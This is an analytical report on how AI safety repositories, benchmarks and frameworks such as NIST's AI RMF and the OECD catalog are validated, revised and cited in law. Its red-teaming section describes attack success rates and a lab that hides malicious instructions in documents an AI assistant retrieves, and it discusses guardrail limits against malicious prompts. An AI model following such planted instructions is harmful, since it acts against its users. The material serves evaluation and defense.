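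SHAP and LIME are defensible as tools for developers, who can test the explanations they produce. If SHAP suggests that a model for reading X-rays relies on the hospital's name, the developer can remove the name, retrain the model and see whether its accuracy drops. A wrong explanation wastes some time, but the follow-up test exposes it. Both methods are also convenient for this kind of checking because they work with almost any model.

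The defense is weaker when the reader can't run a follow-up test. A rejected borrower who gets a list of reasons has no access to the model and may spend a year trying to change an input that played no part in the decision. For high-stakes decisions, some researchers cited by Kaye and Dixon recommend models simple enough to understand without a separate explanation.

The four-fifths rule has a similar defense. It is quick, needs only four numbers, and can help an agency decide where to look first. The 1978 guidelines presented it roughly this way.

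On this account, adding a few sentences of warning to the entries would probably prevent more mistakes than deleting them, since developers can easily find SHAP and LIME without a catalog. The OECD could say which version of SHAP a package uses, what baseline it needs, and that SHAP scores do not show whether a decision was fair. It could also recommend LIME to developers instead of recommending it for legal decisions.

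### Safety benchmarks

The methods in the World Privacy Forum's review date from before the current generation of language models. Curators now list many benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. In a catalog published in October 2023, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority recommended TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model gives true answers, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. Kaye and Dixon report that the agency warned of "imprecise or faulty benchmarks" in the catalog and said that its recommendations did not endorse the tests' reliability or validity. They included the catalog among the 18 tools in their review but did not flag it as they did seven others, because they looked only for the four-fifths rule, SHAP and LIME.

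A safety benchmark is valid if its questions resemble the situations that matter, its grading is correct, and its scores predict how models behave in use. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that models' scores on safety benchmarks often rose with their general ability. The link was strong for TruthfulQA. Many of its questions concern popular misconceptions, so a model that knows more facts will tend to score higher, whether or not it is more honest.

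Grading also causes problems because many benchmarks use another AI model to judge the answers. For example, a judge might catch 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 20 | 40 |
| Harmful answers the judge catches | 18 | 36 |
| Harmless answers the judge flags by mistake | 49 | 48 |
| Reported as harmful | 67 | 84 |

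Model B produces twice as many harmful answers as model A but scores only 25% worse on the benchmark. As harmful answers become rarer, the judge's mistakes account for more of the score, so a judge that was accurate enough for older models may not be accurate enough for safer ones.

A developer can check a judge model by having people grade a sample of the same answers. The OECD describes this kind of check for EduFair-Bench, a test for AI tutors that it listed in November 2026. It mentions no such check in its short description of TrustEval, a broader toolkit from the same month that also relies on a judge model. TrustEval's developers may have done one anyway, but someone choosing from the catalog couldn't tell.

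TrustEval addresses another weakness, the use of fixed test questions, by generating new ones for each run. A model may have seen fixed questions in training, and its developer can keep adjusting it until it passes. New questions reduce both problems, but they also make it harder to compare this year's score with last year's.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough recent review of benchmarks in general. A team of 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, including tests of safety and robustness. They found widespread problems with how researchers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored the answers. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. With the rest, as with the four-fifths rule, researchers could treat a difference as meaningful without checking whether chance could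 have produced it. The other 84% weren't necessarily invalid, since a test can contain good questions even if its results are reported badly.

### Red-teaming

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model misbehave. Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that they got the model to comply with. This rate depends heavily on how hard they tried. If an attack works 1% of the time and the tester makes one attempt per request, the success rate will be about 1%. With 100 independent attempts per request, at least one will succeed for about 63% of requests, so two companies could truthfully report very different rates for the same model.

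Chouldechova and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates have problems of this kind and do not support the conclusions researchers draw from them. Testers may also differ in which requests they count as harmful and in how much of an answer they count as a success.

Some listed tools handle parts of measurement well. The Indirect Prompt Injection Lab, which the OECD added in November 2026, hides malicious instructions in documents that an AI assistant retrieves. It runs the same five attacks on three models, with no defense and with each of four defenses, and distinguishes the assistant's attempts to follow the instructions from actual harm. This makes the comparison between defenses fair, although a defense that stops these five attacks may not stop others.

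A successful attack is strong evidence of a weakness, because anyone can repeat it and see the result, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence of safety. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, and that limit applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried. Red-teaming is better for finding problems to fix than for certifying that a model is safe, and a catalog entry that doesn't distinguish between these uses can cause the same confusion as the entries for SHAP.

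NIST's framework names hardly any tests, so it avoids listing bad ones. Hendrix quotes Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on trustworthy AI, as saying that many questions about how to measure AI systems are "still unsolved research". This caution keeps NIST from repeating the mistake it made with password scores, but it also means small companies have to choose their own tests, often from catalogs whose curators haven't checked them either.

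### How often anyone has checked

Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, looked for evidence of validation among 226 tools for responsible AI and found it for 82 (36.3%). They report 151 tools without it, although 226 minus 82 is 144. Their review excluded tools that offer only one method of explanation, so the figure is weak evidence about SHAP or LIME.

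The standard for validation was also low. Kuehnert and colleagues accepted a real-world pilot, a test of the tool's code or even a hypothetical case study. Their examples of validated tools include Aequitas and AI Fairness 360, two of the packages that the World Privacy Forum flagged. The two reviews don't necessarily contradict each other, because software can calculate a ratio as its developers intended even if that ratio is a poor measure of discrimination.

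Researchers know even less about whether the recommended safeguards reduce harm. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri et al., 2025), from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of AI risks and responses to them, extracts 831 measures from 13 major frameworks and sorts them into four broad categories covering governance, technical security, operations and transparency. This shows which measures the frameworks recommend often and which they neglect, but the paper does not rate how well the measures work. As with companies' safety frameworks, a measure may be common only because later writers copied earlier ones.

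## Do repositories correct or remove weak entries?

A list with some bad entries can still do good if its curator drops them once they fail. Lagging developers would then adopt better practices each time the list improved, and the field's minimum standard would rise without lock-in. If the bad entries stay, each newcomer copies an old mistake and makes it harder to replace. The first two views disagree mainly about which of these happens. The third depends less on the answer, because if developers only copy documents, a better list will mostly give them better documents to copy.

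For a correction to work, someone has to discover that an entry fails, the curator has to change it, and users have to notice. NIST eventually corrected its password rules, but many websites kept the old ones for years. With AI safety practices, the difficulty so far has mostly been in discovering that entries fail and getting curators to change them.

### Four years of the NIST framework

When NIST released the AI RMF in January 2023, it called the framework a "living document" and promised to review it regularly, with a formal review involving outside input no later than 2028. Nearly four years after its release, the framework is still at version 1.0.

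NIST has instead added supplements called profiles, each of which applies the framework to one technology or industry. NIST had released the framework two months after ChatGPT came out, and it published a profile for generative AI on July 26, 2024. That profile covers twelve risks, including confidently worded false statements, and suggests about 200 actions. President Biden had ordered it in October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the profile remains available. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for another profile, for operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

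Profiles are convenient for organizations that already use the framework, since they don't have to relearn it. But a profile can only add to the framework, so if one of the original recommendations turned out to be useless, NIST would have to revise the main text to remove it.

The White House gave the first public instruction to remove material from the framework in its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, which directed NIST to delete references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The White House presented this as a way to protect free speech and keep ideology out of AI. In August 2026 NIST still described the framework as under revision, and by early December it had not published a draft.

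The effect will depend on how broadly NIST reads the instruction. The most obvious target is a category under "govern" on prioritizing workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when managing AI risks. One of its subcategories recommends teams with varied disciplines, experience and demographic backgrounds, so deleting the whole category would also remove the sensible advice to include people other than engineers. Another subcategory, Measure 2.11, calls for organizations to evaluate fairness and bias. NIST could keep this one and still follow the instruction, because a hiring tool can discriminate whether or not its developer has a diversity program. Misinformation comes up mainly in the generative AI profile, which the instruction did not mention.

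Political reasons for a change can be good ones. In medicine, Shekelle and colleagues (2001) argued in *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?* that guidelines may need revision when people come to value outcomes differently, as well as when the evidence changes. An elected government can reasonably decide which risks its agencies should spend time on. But companies and governments with other priorities also use the framework, and a deletion removes information they might want. A chatbot that invents medical advice is equally dangerous whatever NIST calls the problem. If NIST explained each deletion, users could at least tell a change of priorities from a finding that a practice doesn't work.

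### A taxonomy with a date on it

NIST has updated its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning much more often. The taxonomy classifies attacks, such as corrupting a model's training data or altering an input to fool it, and describes defenses. NIST published editions in January 2024 and March 2025, and on November 9, 2026 it released a draft of the next one, with comments due by December 18. Each edition's document number includes a year, so readers can see roughly how old it is and auditors can record which edition a company used.

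The new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), concentrates on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, and has a separate index of attacks on them. NIST (2026) says it drew on a literature review, conversations with experts and its own research. Five people from NIST, Northeastern University, the voice software company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute wrote the draft.

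The taxonomy is easier to revise than the framework. A researcher who finds a new kind of attack can demonstrate it and others can repeat it, which leaves less to argue about. Adding the attack also doesn't oblige any company to reorganize its staff. NIST built the framework by consensus, and many organizations have since matched their own policies to its numbered subcategories. A major revision would make them redo some of that work.

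### From AI to SI

The taxonomy draft also includes a change unrelated to attacks. It refers to "SI systems" because President Trump had ordered federal agencies on September 29, 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order covers websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. The order defines the new term by pointing to the existing legal definition of AI, so the new name does not by itself change which systems a document covers. That could change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

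By the following afternoon, NIST had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence*, though the page still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* also describes working sessions from April and May 2026, months before the order, as discussions of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Profile". The draft that people had been commenting on (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is called *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*.

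Anyone can retitle a web page in a few minutes, but rewriting a framework requires consultation, so it wouldn't be quite fair to compare the single day this took with the sixteen months NIST has spent on the framework. Still, the renaming shows why frequent revisions aren't a reliable sign of a repository's health, since hundreds of pages can change without any practice improving.

*NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (Washington Technology, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, took down its announcement that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would submit models to a NIST center for testing. The article cites a Washington Post report in which a person familiar with the decision attributed it to sensitivities in the White House. The announcement was a press release rather than an entry in a repository, but the same department oversees both.

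### What makes NIST change a document

| Document | Change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Generative AI profile, July 2024 | New technology and a presidential order |
| AI RMF | Instruction to delete three subjects, July 2025 | Politics |
| Attack taxonomy | Draft on attacks against agents, November 2026 | New technology and research |
| Guide to technology risk across an organization | Draft revision, October 2026 | Partly new guidance from the White House budget office |
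| Information security handbook | First draft revision since 2006, October 2026 | New threats, regulations and NIST guidelines |
| Web pages and new drafts | "AI" becomes "SI", from September 2026 | Politics |

NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) gives the reasons for changing the risk guide, and NIST (2026) gives the reasons for changing the handbook.

Politics and evidence are harder to separate than the table suggests, because a political instruction can also lead an agency to collect evidence. The Action Plan that ordered the deletions also led NIST to hold a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updates to the agency's general guidelines on responding to cyberattacks among the areas for future work.

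NIST has not cited evidence that a recommended practice had failed as a reason for these changes. It did act on such evidence with passwords, though slowly, after researchers tested its old scoring method on stolen passwords. Researchers have nothing similar to test in most of the AI RMF. The framework names so few tests that hardly any result could prompt NIST to remove something.

### How the OECD removes tools

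Unlike NIST, the OECD has a standing rule for removing entries. It says it will remove any that have gone two years without an update. Twice a year, it works with business, civil society and trade union groups to encourage organizations to submit new tools and update old ones.

This rule removes tools that have gone two years without an update, regardless of how well they work. A fairness package that calculates a misleading ratio could stay in the catalog indefinitely if its developer released a new version every year. A correct method for calculating the margin of error in a test score would have to be removed after two years if its developer never updated it, even if it needed no changes. The rule is reasonable because abandoned software tends to stop working and may have security holes that nobody fixes, but buyers can't use it to judge whether the remaining tools do what they are supposed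 to do.

The OECD says it vets submissions, but a disclaimer at the bottom of the catalog's page describes the tools and metrics as "not vetted or endorsed by the OECD". Perhaps the staff check the descriptions but not the tools, although the OECD also asks contributors to verify their own information. For software the OECD finds automatically, ChatGPT fills in some fields, such as a tool's purpose and intended users, before a review for data quality. None of these steps requires anyone to run the tool on a case where the right answer is known.

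The OECD names Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to their software and benchmark results, as a source of new metrics for its catalog. Meta, which owned the site, shut it down in July 2025. If the two-year rule also applies to metrics, those that nobody has updated since then should start to drop out of the catalog in July 2027, regardless of their quality.

The World Privacy Forum's criticism of SHAP and LIME in December 2023 was a fair test of whether the OECD corrects its catalog entries. The catalog still listed both without a warning in February 2026, although there had been time for about four of its twice-yearly reviews. The OECD may have disagreed with the criticism.

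Users of the catalog can submit "use cases" that describe their experience with a tool and are linked to its entry. These could include reports of a tool failing, but a company has little reason to announce that a tool it relied on missed a serious fault in one of the company's products. A curator who wanted such reports would probably have to accept them anonymously or ask users for them directly.

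### How long does an entry stay good?

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, doubles about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software. If that pace held, a curator who updated a repository once a year would find at each update that AI could complete tasks about ten times as long as it could at the last one.

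| Time between updates | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (OECD reviews) | 1.7 | 3 times |
| 20 months (the gap before NIST's latest taxonomy draft) | 5.6 | 47 times |
| 2 years (OECD limit for removal) | 6.7 | 102 times |
| 3 years | 10 | 1,024 times |

A tool could therefore stay in the OECD's catalog unchanged while the systems it was built to test became able to do tasks a hundred times as long. In May 2026 a NIST official named Pillitteri acknowledged that the agency's standards can't keep pace with technologies like AI, according to Washington Technology.

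Researchers have measured how quickly medical guidelines go out of date. Shekelle, Ortiz and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality Clinical Practice Guidelines*, asked experts about 17 guidelines from a US health agency and searched for newer research. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers couldn't reach a conclusion about the last. They estimated that half of such guidelines were out of date after 5.8 years and one in ten after about three and a half, and recommended reviewing them every three years. The sample was small, but no one seems to have done a similar study of a catalog of AI safety tools.

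The table exaggerates the problem for some entries and doesn't show it for others. A benchmark made of fixed questions can become useless within months, once models get nearly all of them right or have seen them in training. A model card's section on intended use stays useful much longer, because buyers still need to know what a model is for when it becomes more capable. The four-fifths rule was as unreliable for small groups of applicants in 1978 as it is now. A curator who looked only at age would replace the benchmark too late and never notice the rule's flaw.

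Some medical bodies now maintain "living" guidelines, whose editors watch for new studies and update individual recommendations without waiting for a scheduled review. The World Health Organization did this for Covid-19 drugs. In September 2021 it recommended a pair of antibodies, casirivimab and imdevimab, for some patients. The Omicron variant then spread, and laboratory tests indicated that the antibodies no longer worked against it. A year after the first recommendation, the organization strongly advised against them. A jailbreak test can become outdated in a similar way as models change.

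The organization could do this much work because new trials were arriving almost continuously, it had staff to analyze them, and the emergency justified the expense. A curator of AI safety practices who checked for new evidence every week would often find none, because few people test whether those practices reduce harm.

### Designs that could correct themselves

The OECD currently requires only an update after two years. The easiest improvement would be to require evidence that the tool still does its job, such as a test on a current model, and to set different deadlines for different kinds of entry. A collection of jailbreak prompts might need a new test every six months, while a mathematical formula might almost never need one. But someone has to produce the evidence. Companies that sell tools will do it readily, and their results will probably be flattering. Free tools with no owner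 might lapse even if they were better than the commercial ones.

Grades would help with the opposite problem, entries that should stay visible but not be recommended. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises doctors on screening and prevention, gives an A or B to services that doctors should offer, a D to those it advises against, and an I where the evidence is insufficient. A doctor who looks up a D service learns that experts examined and rejected it, whereas a developer who looks for a tool that the OECD has removed finds nothing and may assume it hasn't been listed yet. In an AI catalog, most entries would probably start with an I. Their owners would dislike the grade, but buyers would learn more from it than from a count of GitHub stars.

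A single grade can still mislead if a method works in one setting and not in another. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) discusses this problem for robustness, a system's ability to keep performing when its inputs change. The EU's AI Act requires robustness of high-risk systems without saying how to measure it. The paper compares two systems that use the same general type of neural network to detect disease in medical images. One looks for kidney cancer in tissue samples, and its developers tested it against six kinds of deliberate attack. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and checked whether it still worked on American ones. Either team would have learned very little from the other's test about the risk it was worried about.

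Tamponi and colleagues propose a repository, run by the European standards organizations, that would link each practice to the risks it addresses and state its limitations. It would also show which benchmarks suit which kinds of system. Companies could add new methods and describe their experience, and their contributions would be advisory until the next official update. The researchers consider the OECD's catalog a useful starting point but "not up to date".

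This design works well for adding new methods. It is less clear how old ones would be removed, since the proposal leaves official updates to organizations that are slow. These organizations were supposed to deliver the AI Act's standards by the end of April 2025, but when Tamponi and colleagues wrote, the standards were not expected until early 2026. A cautious company may also ignore the advisory entries, because only the official standards give it a legal presumption that it complies.

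NIST is trying to speed up the start of the standards process. In its "zero drafts" pilot, the agency collects suggestions, writes a thorough draft, and later hands it to a standards organization. The first draft covers public documentation of AI systems, which includes model cards. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) lists September 16 as the comment deadline, less than seven weeks after the announcement. This could produce a first standard sooner, but the organization that takes over the draft will still need a way to revise it.

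In June 2026, NIST announced that one of its senior scientists, Apostol Vassilev, had proved that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every possible malicious prompt. Vassilev, who also helped write the attack taxonomy, built on the logician Kurt Gödel's work from 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and that adding one of them as a new rule still leaves others. Guardrails have a similar weakness because each repair leaves some other prompt that gets through, which is a mathematical argument for constant revision.

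Vassilev therefore recommends that organizations keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding an attack take more resources than it is worth. This implies that a repository's list of known jailbreaks will never be complete, and that a good score on it should be reported with its date. The proof doesn't establish how rare the remaining attacks are or how quickly anyone will find them, so a curator can't use it to decide whether to update weekly or yearly. It concerns guardrails, so it gives no reason to keep rewriting a template for model cards.

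### What frequent changes cost

Vassilev concedes that continuous updating "may be expensive". Developers bear much of that expense. When a curator revises a list, each company has to find what has changed, rewrite policies, retrain staff and perhaps repeat tests. Test results from before and after the revision may no longer be comparable.

Suppose each revision takes a developer 80 hours of work. Suppose also that the losses from an old list, in useless tests and missed faults, start at zero and grow steadily, reaching the equivalent of 40 hours a year when the list is one year old and 80 when it is two. In a faster-moving field, these losses might grow four times as quickly.

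| Time between revisions | Cost per year, slow field | Cost per year, fast field |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 170 hours | 200 hours |
| 1 year | 100 hours | **160 hours** |
| 2 years | **80 hours** | 200 hours |
| 4 years | 100 hours | 340 hours |

The best interval is two years in the slow field and one year in the fast one. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for other numbers in the same model. If lists go out of date four times as fast, the curator should revise them only twice as often, because each revision takes as much work as before. Rapid progress in AI is a reason to update more often than medicine does, but not a hundred times more often.

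Developers will probably want slower revisions than the table suggests, because they do all the work of adapting to a new list, while much of the harm from an outdated one falls on other people. Small companies have the best reason to complain, since 80 hours, or two weeks' work for one person, is a much larger share of staff time at a company with fifteen employees than at one with fifteen thousand. A law that requires developers to follow the current version of a list would also make each revision legally binding.

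The renaming of AI has some of these drawbacks without the benefits. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* describes it as a terminology challenge for companies' governance programs, since the legal definitions have stayed the same. Giella reports that California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep the term "artificial intelligence". A company that deals with both governments may therefore need documents that use both terms.

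A curator could make changes easier to keep up with by separating urgent corrections from routine revisions. A warning that a test gives wrong answers should go out at once, with a note of the evidence. New wording and reorganized categories can wait for a dated edition, perhaps once a year, that lists the changes and allows time to adapt. A company with one person responsible for compliance could then ignore most announcements without missing the important ones.

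## What happens when laws and courts point to a repository

NIST calls its AI framework voluntary and cannot punish a company for ignoring it. But some legislatures and courts, which can punish companies, now use this framework or similar ones to judge whether a company behaved responsibly. As a result, when a curator revises one of these frameworks, the change may affect what a company is liable for.

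A law can require companies to follow a framework, offer a safe harbor that protects them from liability if they followed a named standard, or require them to disclose which standards they use. Where no statute applies, a court may still treat a framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

| Legal use | Example | Framework it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Colorado's 2024 act, which never took effect | Latest version of the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent |
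| Safe harbor | Texas's act, in force since January 2026 | Most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile, or another recognized framework |
| Disclosure | California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act | National and international standards in general |
| Evidence of reasonable care | Lawsuits over injuries | Whatever guidance the two sides present |

### Duties, defenses and disclosure

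The act from the Colorado General Assembly (2024) applied to AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. A business that used one had to run a program to find and reduce the risk of discrimination. The program had to be "reasonable considering" the latest version of the AI RMF, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI, or another recognized framework at least as strict as the act. Whether it was reasonable also depended on the size of the business and the sensitivity of its data. The framework was therefore a standard for judging the program, and a business did not have to carry out every step in it. Some businesses with fewer than fifty employees were exempt.

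The same act gave companies a defense if the state's attorney general sued. A company had to show that it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to show that it otherwise complied with both the latest AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework or one that the attorney general had designated. The duty, by contrast, had listed the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as alternatives.

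It would have been hard to prove compliance with the AI RMF, because subcategories such as Measure 2.7 name no test or pass mark.

Texas offers a safe harbor without a matching duty. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's review for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes it as a defense for companies that comply with the AI RMF. The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* is narrower than that, naming NIST's generative AI profile rather than the AI RMF itself. A company that relies on the profile must also have discovered the violation through an internal review. A company that learns of a violation from outside feedback or its own testing has a defense without following any framework.

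The act mostly bans intentional harms, such as designing a system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. Fines run from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation, but a company has 60 days to fix a problem before the attorney general can sue. The state will probably review many companies and punish few, as Ferraro and Saber (2025) predicted in *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*.

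Those reviews may affect documentation more than the safe harbor does. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of a system's intended use, type of training data, evaluation metrics and known limitations. Model cards have similar sections, so a company with a complete card would already have much of this information.

California's law requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework describing how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement, according to Fryc. A developer could apparently comply by disclosing that it uses few outside standards.

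California also forbids these developers to make materially false statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. This directly discourages decoupling, since a company that publishes one thing and does another risks a fine of up to $1 million. The rule may also encourage companies to promise less.

### Which version counts?

A law that cites a framework can adopt one fixed version, which lawyers call static reference, or whatever version is current, which they call dynamic reference. Colorado's act used "the latest version" and Texas's uses "the most recent version", so both references are dynamic.

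Suppose NIST publishes a second version of the generative AI profile in March 2027 that drops some recommended actions and adds others. In April, a Texas company finds a violation through an internal review.

| | If the law named the July 2024 version | Under the Texas law as written |
|---|---|---|
| Company still follows the 2024 version | Keeps the defense | May lose the defense |
| Company has switched to the 2027 version | May lose the defense | Keeps the defense |
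| Who can change the terms of the defense | Texas Legislature | NIST, as well as the Texas Legislature |

Under the law as written, the change would apply without anyone in Texas voting on it, and companies would get no time to adapt. The effect would be milder than the table suggests, because a company needs to comply only "substantially" and can rely on another recognized framework instead. But a company that had built its whole program on the 2024 profile might not know whether that program still qualified until a court ruled.

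Static reference avoids surprises, but the law can go out of date. Texas holds a regular legislative session only every other year, so a company might have to keep running an obsolete test for two years or more to keep its legal defense.

Dynamic reference also lets federal politics change state law. The White House has told NIST to delete three subjects, including misinformation, from the AI RMF. Colorado's act named the main framework, so the deletion would have changed both the act's duty and its defense. The Texas act names the profile, so the wording of its defense would stay the same if NIST changed only the main framework. If NIST also removed misinformation from the profile, a Texas company could stop working on that risk and still qualify for the defense.

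The Texas act identifies the profile by its full title, which begins with "Artificial Intelligence", and NIST may retitle the next version because of the federal order to call AI "Super Intelligence". A court would probably treat the retitled version as the same document, but a company would have to make that argument.

Dynamic reference also faces a constitutional objection. Some state courts have held that a legislature can't hand its lawmaking power to an outside body by adopting that body's future rules in advance. The objection is weaker when following the outside rules is one of several ways to qualify for an optional defense than when it is a duty. A legislature could avoid the objection by naming one version and letting a state official approve later ones. Colorado's attorney general could add frameworks to the list but could not stop a new NIST version from counting.

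### Colorado removes the reference

If a legal reference entrenches a framework, Colorado should have found it hard to remove one. It took the state two years.

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but complained that it created a "complex compliance regime", and he soon set up a working group to revise it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), businesses also strongly opposed the act, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. The attorney general agreed not to enforce it during the case.

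The legislature had postponed the 2024 act's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026. On May 14, Polis signed a replacement that both houses had passed by overwhelming majorities. The 2024 act therefore never took effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) noted.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the risk program, the defense, and all mention of NIST and ISO. It states that compliance is no defense under any other law. From January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays the law, developers must tell the businesses that use their systems about intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data, and known limitations. A model card could supply much of this. The legislature listed the required disclosures in the statute instead of pointing to a template, so only another vote can change them.

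Naming the NIST framework in a statute did not protect it from determined opponents. But the case is weak evidence about lock-in, because the reference never had time to become established. Some companies had probably started to prepare, but none had spent years complying under threat of a lawsuit, and no judge had interpreted the defense. In Arthur's model, this kind of accumulated use makes a method hard to displace.

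The legislature removed the duties after businesses objected to their cost. It didn't choose a better framework or conclude that NIST's advice was wrong. A safe harbor could last longer, because it costs companies nothing unless they choose to use it, and those that have paid for a program based on it have a reason to defend it. Texas will be a better test once its law has been in force for several years.

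Colorado's wording has also lasted longer than the act itself. Fryc lists bills in Washington and New York that follow Colorado's original approach, and Montana has a narrower law that requires a risk framework for AI in critical infrastructure. Legislators copy one another's statutes much as developers copy templates, so repealing a reference in one state does not stop it from spreading.

### Reasonable care in court

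Most people who sue over an injury have to show negligence, meaning that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. Voluntary guidance can help a jury decide how much care was reasonable. In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), a child was hurt on a school playground, and the trial judge excluded national safety guidelines because the district had never adopted them. A South Carolina appeals court ruled that the jury should have heard about them. A court could likewise let a jury hear about the AI RMF in a case against a developer that has never used it.

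Fryc says at one point that courts are "already using" frameworks like the AI RMF to define the standard of care. The rulings cited for this are about playgrounds, cruise ships and other physical hazards. They make it likely that courts will admit AI frameworks as evidence, but they don't show courts already doing so.

If meeting the usual standard were always enough to avoid liability, courts would make lock-in worse, because a company could ignore any better method that its competitors also ignored. The main protection against this is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 federal appeals ruling. Two tugboats had lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. With working radio receivers, the crews could have heard the forecast and taken shelter, but neither tug had one. Receivers were cheap, but most tug companies did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand held the tug owners liable anyway,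 writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

Hand added that some tugs did carry radios, which was enough to show that the others had been too slack. In the same way, if a catalog lists an effective and affordable test, an injured person can use the entry to show that the test was available, even if few developers run it. The same rule can therefore lead lagging developers to adopt the listed practices and leading developers to go beyond them.

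In a later case, Hand expressed the idea as a formula, under which a precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. Suppose an extra safety test costs $50,000 a year and would reduce the chance of a $20 million loss by half a percentage point. The expected saving is $100,000, so a developer that skips the test is negligent even if no repository lists it. If the test cost $150,000, skipping it would be reasonable. Courts seldom calculate like this, and for most AI risks nobody knows the probability, so each side's experts would probably fall back on what other companies do.

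Following industry standards is also no guarantee against punitive damages, the extra sums that punish especially bad conduct. Fryc cites three rulings as exceptions to courts' usual leniency:

- In *General Motors v. Moseley* (1994), the manufacturer had resisted a safer design on grounds of cost.
- In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), the company knew of a remaining danger and neither warned people nor fixed it. A seat in one of its minivans had collapsed backward in a crash and killed a baby.
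- In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Ford* (1995), the manufacturer had knowingly put people in danger.

In each case, the company's own knowledge counted against it. AI developers publish a good deal about what their models can do wrong, and that knowledge could also count against a developer that documents a serious risk and releases the model unchanged.

Some lawsuits don't depend on negligence. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm from a defective product however careful it was. Most courts still let juries hear about industry standards when deciding whether a product was defective, but a minority, including Pennsylvania's, do not. In those courts, following the AI RMF might not help the developer at all.

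The *T.J. Hooper* rule is a slow check on lock-in. Someone has to be hurt, sue, and prove that a better precaution would have prevented the harm, and the tug owners did not get a final ruling until four years after the storm. Many cases end in settlements, from which other companies learn little. Many US courts also don't apply the rule in medical malpractice cases, where they still judge doctors mainly by what other doctors customarily do.

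Legislators can also override the rule. Fryc describes bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would protect companies that follow outside standards from product liability suits. Developers would have to test their systems in line with "industry best practices" and file a data sheet with the attorney general, while businesses that use AI would need only a risk framework based on outside standards. A judge who thought the whole industry had fallen behind could then do much less about it. The Texas safe harbor is less of a concern, because it covers only penalties the attorney general seeks under that one act.

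### Official standards in Europe

The EU gives official standards a legal effect similar to a safe harbor. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets a harmonized standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. European standards organizations write these standards at the European Commission's request. Authorities can still show that a system falls short. A company can instead prove compliance in another way, but this may cost more. For some biometric systems, for example, a developer must have an outside body assess its product unless it has applied the standards in full.

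The presumption begins only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The reference is static, because it names a particular edition. If the standards organization later revises its text, the old edition keeps its legal effect until the Commission lists the new one, usually with a transition period. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard, and the Commission can withdraw its reference. An EU official looks at each edition before it takes legal effect, whereas a new NIST profile takes effect in Texas without state review.

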